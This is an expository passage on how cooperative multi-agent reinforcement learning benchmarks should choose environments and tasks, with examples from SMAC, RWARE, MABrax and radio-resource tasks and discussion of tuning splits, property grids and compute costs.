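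Gorsane and colleagues found that the choice of tasks can overturn a published result in cooperative MARL. They reanalyzed the data that Samvelyan and colleagues released with SMAC, which has five runs each of IQL, COMA, VDN and QMIX on 14 maps. Over all 14 maps, QMIX reached higher final performance than VDN and learned faster, as the original study had reported. They then kept only six maps, two easy, two medium and two hard, a typical number and mix for papers in the field. On these six (corridor, 5m_vs_6m, bane_vs_bane, 6h_vs_8z, 3s_vs_5z and 2s_vs_1sc), QMIX and VDN performed equally well and VDN learned faster.

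Both analyses used the same runs, with the same kind of reward and the same kind of action space, so neither reward nor action space can explain the change. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, and one example doesn't show how many of those choices would reverse the result. More seeds on the six maps in this example would only have made the researchers more certain that QMIX and VDN were equal there.

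## How many and which environments a reliable comparison needs

The six-map example comes from a survey by Gorsane and colleagues, who recorded the environments, tasks and statistics in 75 cooperative MARL papers accepted at conferences between 2016 and 2022. According to *JaxMARL*, which uses the same data, half of the papers used one environment, 30 per cent used two, and only 20 per cent used three or more.

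### What papers have done

A reliable comparison needs more than one environment, even though SMAC and MPE, the two most popular, each contain many tasks. SMAC has 23 maps, but the field never agreed on which to use, so a researcher can pick them after seeing the results without readers knowing. Many of the maps have also become too easy. By 2021, the best published win rate on most of the 14 most popular maps was at or near 100 per cent, so a better algorithm could score little or no higher on them.

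A third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. Gorsane and colleagues also collected the win rates that different papers reported for QMIX on the map MMM2. These win rates still differed after the researchers accounted for the game version, the length of training and every other detail the papers mentioned, so some of the variation must come from choices the papers did not report.

Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, extended the survey to 29 papers published between April and December 2022. SMAC was still the most common environment by a large margin, with MPE second, and few papers used LBF or RWARE. Researchers had begun to replace the Easy SMAC maps with harder ones, which makes a comparison more demanding but not broader. Among the baselines, COMA appeared in none of the 29 papers, and independent learners had become rarer, although the 2021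 benchmark had found them competitive on many tasks.

Evidence for later years is less complete. Papadopoulos and colleagues list the environments in which researchers had previously tested each of the eleven algorithms in their 2025 benchmark. The entries for QPLEX, EMC and MASER contain only SMAC, and only those for HAPPO and MAT-DEC include an environment with continuous actions. Some newer papers test more broadly, with three environments in *HCPO* and four in *MA-FPPO*, but a handful of papers can't establish a trend.

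### Separate tasks for tuning and testing

Gorsane and colleagues used their findings to propose a protocol. Researchers train each algorithm ten times per task, for 2 million steps if it is off-policy and 20 million if it is on-policy. They test the current policy over 32 episodes every 10,000 steps, and the final score is the absolute metric, measured over 320 episodes. All baselines get the same computing budget for tuning. The protocol also calls for more than one environment, and for the designers of each environment to name a compulsory minimum set of tasks so that researchers can't leave out tasks with poor results.

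These rules deal well with cherry-picking but give little guidance on which environments to combine. A paper that used SMAC and MPE would meet the requirement for more than one environment, even though most tasks in both have dense rewards and researchers usually run both with discrete actions. The default step counts also reflect common practice on SMAC. They are half of what the 2021 benchmark used for each type of algorithm in RWARE, where rewards are hardest to find.

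A deeper problem is environment overfitting, in which an algorithm does well in one environment but poorly across the wider range of problems its designers care about. Whiteson and colleagues described this problem in 2011 and, borrowing from supervised learning, proposed tuning the algorithms on one set of environments drawn from the wider range and comparing them only on a second set drawn from the same range.

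Cooperative MARL benchmarks rarely keep tuning tasks fully separate from evaluation tasks. Papoudakis and colleagues did so partly, by tuning on one task per environment. In RWARE they tuned on Tiny 4p, so their results on Small 4p are a fairer test of the settings. MAPPO led IPPO on both tasks. Mahjoub and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately on every task. Their scores show what each algorithm can achieve after careful tuning, which is useful to someone who will also tune it, but not how well it works on a task it hasn't been tuned for.

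Tuning on separate tasks can also require fewer runs. With 40 tuning rounds on each of 45 tasks, one algorithm needs 1,800 tuning runs before the 450 runs that produce its scores. Tuning on eight separate tasks would take 320.

Holding back tasks can also test whether a trained policy works on tasks it never saw. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on recorded data and tests them on different tasks in LBF, RWARE, SMAX and the grid puzzle Connector. In *MARL-BattleGrounds*, Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy (2026) compared sixteen multi-agent benchmarks and games and found that none holds back maps for evaluation. Their own simulator, a competitive game between teams of up to five, has 42 maps for training, five for validation and five for testing.

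The usual way to get enough unseen tasks is to generate them by computer, as SMACv2 does on a small scale. Kirk and colleagues objected in a 2021 survey that generated tasks can make research less precise. If every run uses a different mixture of layouts, a researcher who sees a score change can't easily tell which feature of the tasks caused it, and the variation hides small improvements. Gorsane and colleagues partly agree. They prefer benchmarks that test generalisation, but think fixed tasks can be better for small, exact steps in algorithm design, provided that the environment's designers choose the tasks and specify their settings. Singh and colleagues counter that a hand-picked set carries its designers' biases, and that it may be hard to know which tasks matter until researchers have already overfitted to the environment.

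A researcher can avoid much of this conflict by generating tasks at random once and then fixing them. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation*, using a benchmark where vehicles share radio channels. They trained on tens of thousands of generated road layouts and evaluated every algorithm on the same nine others. Because they had also used those nine to choose which training checkpoints to keep, they then tested the chosen policies on 100 further layouts. Scores on the two sets differed by 0.02 on average, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a strong reference method scores 1, and the main conclusions stayed the same.

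### Adding tasks or covering properties

A suite of 20 SMAC maps is more thorough than a suite of eight tasks from several environments only if the extra maps differ enough in ways that affect the algorithms. The grid below sorts tasks from earlier sections by reward density, action type and number of agents.

| Reward and actions | Up to five agents | Six or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, discrete | SMAC 3m | SMAC 27m_vs_30m |
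| Sparse, discrete | RWARE Tiny 4p | LBF on a 30x30 grid, seven agents |
| Dense, continuous | MABrax walker, two agents | MABrax half-cheetah, six agents |
| Sparse, continuous | Continuous Predator-Prey, three predators | Continuous Predator-Prey, nine predators |

With its default reward, every SMAC map belongs in the first row of the table. Twenty maps with teams of similar size therefore fill only one of the eight cells, and a selection ranging from two marines to 27 fills only two. The eight tasks in the table fill all eight cells.

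Suppose a researcher wants to know an algorithm's average score over the whole grid, with scores between 0 and 1. If all $M$ tasks come from one cell and each has $N$ seeds, the typical error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\sigma_{cell}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{within}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{seed}^2}{MN}}$$

where $\sigma_{cell}$ measures how much the algorithm's true score varies between cells, $\sigma_{within}$ how much it varies between tasks in the same cell, and $\sigma_{seed}$ how much it varies between runs. More maps shrink the second and third terms but never the first. If every cell supplies the same number of tasks, the first term disappears.

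If the three quantities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and each task is run with five seeds, the 20 maps from one cell give a typical error of 0.40. The eight tasks from eight cells give 0.07, with 40 runs instead of 100. If the three properties made no difference to the score ($\sigma_{cell}=0$), the 20 maps would have the smaller error, 0.05 against 0.07. Covering the grid therefore adds little error if the properties don't matter and avoids a large error if they do.

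One task per cell still gives limited evidence, because tasks within a cell can differ as much as the cells do, as they did for QMIX on the hardest SMAC maps. If $\sigma_{within}$ is also 0.4, the error of the eight-task suite rises to 0.14. Adding a second task to each cell lowers it to 0.10 and brings the total to sixteen tasks, still fewer than the 23 maps in SMAC. A second task also helps the researcher judge whether a surprising score comes from the cell or from a quirk of one task.

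The number of agents earns its place in the grid. In the 2025 benchmark by Papadopoulos and colleagues, QPLEX had the best score of all eleven algorithms on Spread with four agents. With eight agents it had the worst, and MAPPO had the best. The reward and the actions were of the same kind in both tasks. (QPLEX's results with eight agents varied enormously between runs, so its last place is less certain than its fall.)

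### Designs that vary one property at a time

Properties other than these three could also matter. Each new property with two values doubles the number of cells, so a grid with six properties has 64. With two tasks per cell, ten seeds and five algorithms, it would take 6,400 runs. Some recent benchmarks need fewer runs because they change one factor at a time.

Wang and colleagues built a series of increasingly complex tasks. Each agent is a radio link between two vehicles and picks one of four channels and one of four power levels. Links on the same channel interfere with each other, and all agents share a reward that depends on how much data gets through. The first task has four agents, one fixed road layout and a single decision. Later tasks add more time steps, random changes in signal strength, more agents, changing road layouts and, finally, agents that see only local information. They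 trained eight algorithms with five seeds each. On the longer tasks, actor-critic methods trained for about 6.7 times as many environment steps as value-based ones, with a broadly similar amount of computation.

On the first task all eight algorithms scored between 0.98 and 1.00, with the value-based methods very slightly ahead. VDN and QMIX found the best joint action in 91 per cent of their runs and the actor-critic methods in only about half. The order then reversed, and the gap grew:

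| Task | QMIX | VDN | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed layout, 16 agents | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Changing layouts, 4 agents | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Changing layouts, 8 agents | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Changing layouts, 16 agents | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Changing layouts, 16 agents, local view | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Every rung has dense rewards and discrete actions, so these results all belong in the first row of the grid, and neither property can explain why PPO went from slightly behind to nearly half a point ahead. Changing layouts hurt the value-based methods most, but mainly when teams were large, and they hardly mattered with four agents. A design that varied only the layout or only the team size would have missed most of the effect.

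In the 16-agent setting, Wang and colleagues also compared policies trained on one layout with policies trained on thousands, testing both on layouts from the training set. An independent Q-learner scored 0.80 with a separate policy for each layout and 0.35 with one policy for all of them, while IPPO fell only from 0.94 to 0.85. The shared policies scored the same on unseen layouts as on seen ones. The Q-learner therefore had trouble learning one policy for many layouts but no added trouble with unfamiliar ones, a distinction that a ranking alone could not show.

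Each step of a ladder adds to the ones before it, so the effect of changing layouts is measured with random signal changes already in place. A different order might give different results.

In STAT, a test environment where agents on a grid divide up a list of jobs, Cardei and colleagues varied the grid size, the number of jobs and the number of agents one at a time, keeping the rest fixed. A larger grid lowered returns, mostly because agents spent longer travelling, and more jobs generally raised them. Adding agents helped some algorithms and not others, so team size is the most likely of the three to reorder a ranking.

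Adding environments would not reveal some differences between algorithms if return were the only measure. In STAT, when two agents choose the same job, the nearer one gets it and the other loses a step. In 121 of 276 pairwise comparisons of algorithms on nine versions of the environment, the returns were within 1 per cent of each other. In 38 of those 121, one algorithm lost at least twice as many agent steps this way as the other.

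Reward sharing can also change which algorithm ranks first. Bettini and colleagues note that the environments in their library differ in reward sharing as well as in action space. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, varied only reward sharing in 20 tasks where agents have partly conflicting interests. Each task has three versions, in which an agent receives its own payoff, its own payoff plus a weighted share of its partners' payoffs, or a payoff that all agents share.

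In a task modelled on Apple's App Store, the best independent learner beat the best CTDE method by 8.1 per cent when agents received only their own payoffs. The CTDE method led by 1.7 per cent with partly shared payoffs and by 3.5 per cent with fully shared payoffs. Moving from individual to partly shared payoffs changed which class led in 11 of the 20 tasks, in nine of them in the same direction as in the App Store task. Some of the 11 changes could be chance, because the margins are small and each compares the best of several algorithms with the best of several others. Fully cooperative benchmarks always use a shared reward, so these results apply to them only indirectly. However, a ranking from a shared-reward task may not hold in a setting where each robot or company has its own goal.

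The reward also affected whether some algorithms trained at all. On a task with six agents, MADDPG and two related algorithms broke down numerically in every run with partly or fully shared payoffs, but 35 of 39 runs finished normally when agents received only their own payoffs. A benchmark with only one of these rewards would have shown the algorithms either always failing or mostly working, depending on the reward. In shorter experiments, however, all three algorithms broke down under every reward.

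### Breadth and its price

The comparison by Mahjoub and colleagues that introduced Sable is among the broadest so far, with 45 tasks from six environments. LBF and RWARE have sparse rewards and discrete actions, SMAX has dense rewards and discrete actions, and MABrax and Spread have dense rewards and continuous actions. The sixth environment is Connector. The study also tests how well Sable scales to teams of more than a thousand agents.

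Sable won 34 of the study's 45 tasks, but none of the five MABrax robot tasks. Without those five, its record would have been 34 of 40, and readers would have had no warning about its results on robot control. Only eight of the 45 tasks, the five robots and three sizes of Spread, have continuous actions, so a plain count of wins mostly reflects discrete tasks. No task combines sparse rewards with continuous actions.

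Testing many environments helps little if the algorithms don't learn in them. *MARLlib* compares 17 algorithms on 23 tasks from five environments, selected partly for their variety in reward density and action space. It nominally covers combinations of these properties better than most studies, but with four seeds per task and several near-zero scores on the two-agent walker, some of its results provide little usable information.

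Benchmark suites are narrow mainly because of the computing time they require. The 2021 benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues used 138,916 CPU hours, not counting tuning, which is almost 16 years on a single processor core. Its matrix games take hardly any time, so the other 855 runs averaged about 160 hours each. At that rate, 16 tasks with ten seeds and five algorithms would need about 130,000 hours, or 85 days on a machine with 64 cores. Run times also differ greatly between algorithms. In the 2025 benchmark, an Overcooked run took 19 hours on average with MAA2C and three and a half days with QMIX.

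Faster simulators have changed this calculation for some environments. JAX is a Python library that compiles numerical code for graphics processors. When the simulator and the learning algorithm are written in it, thousands of copies of a task can run on one chip without moving data to and from the main processor. *JaxMARL* reports that 1,024 complete training runs of QMIX on an MPE task took 198 seconds on one graphics processor, while the older PyMARL needed 70 minutes for a single run. Hawili and colleagues train a PPO team at about a million game steps a minute, so the 40 million steps that RWARE studies often use would take about 40 minutes in their game.

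Longer training can matter as much as more tasks. One study's strongest PPO baseline lost to all three scripted opponents after 40 million steps but won 579 of 600 games against them after 250 million. Evaluating it only at 40 million steps would have led to a very different conclusion about the algorithm.

JAX environments get their speed from running many copies at once. A single copy of the MPE task Spread is about 15 times slower in JAX than in the original simulator, and the JAX version becomes hundreds of times faster only with 10,000 copies. *JaxMARL* recommends SMAX, Overcooked and Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, as a minimum set for testing CTDE methods. However, the library's own comparison of PPO with Q-learning leaves out Hanabi and the largest SMAX maps because their replay buffers need too much memory.

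Adding seeds also doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks, though researchers may be tempted to do so when runs take little compute. With a budget of 200 runs per algorithm, 40 tasks with five seeds each give a more accurate average than 20 tasks with ten, provided the additional tasks are not near-copies of the first 20. However, the confidence interval on each task is less reliable with five seeds.

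A large study can be expensive even when the simulator needs little compute. Pant and Yu spent $10,500 on cloud computing for a study of 16 algorithms, 20 tasks and three rewards, and some runs of one algorithm would have taken about 90 hours each.

### When a narrow suite is enough

Not every paper needs to cover the grid. *JaxMARL* recommends different minimum sets for different research questions: MABrax alone for continuous actions, and Hanabi and Overcooked for zero-shot coordination, where agents must work with partners they have never met. SMAC results are little evidence of that ability, so adding 20 SMAC maps would mostly increase the compute needed.

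The same reasoning applies to engineers with a specific application. Wang and colleagues built their own benchmark because they could not tell how far results from standard environments applied to interference between radio links. An engineer choosing an algorithm for this use learns more from their 16-agent task than from any average over StarCraft battles and warehouses. Gorsane and colleagues make a similar allowance for baselines, requiring that a new value-based method for discrete actions be compared with at least the best existing method of the same type.

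A narrow suite still needs variety within its chosen area. The radio benchmark would have been misleading with four agents and a single road layout, even for someone who cared only about radio channels. A study of warehouse robots should likewise include several map sizes and team sizes, more than one request rate, and some tasks not used for tuning, but it can leave out tasks such as controlling robot joints or playing StarCraft.

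Conclusions become unreliable when they cover more kinds of environment than the benchmark suite does. EMC and MASER did well on sparse-reward versions of SMAC, which was good evidence about StarCraft battles with fewer rewards but not about sparse rewards in general. Both methods later did badly in RWARE. A single RWARE map in the original experiments would have been enough to raise doubts about whether the results generalized.
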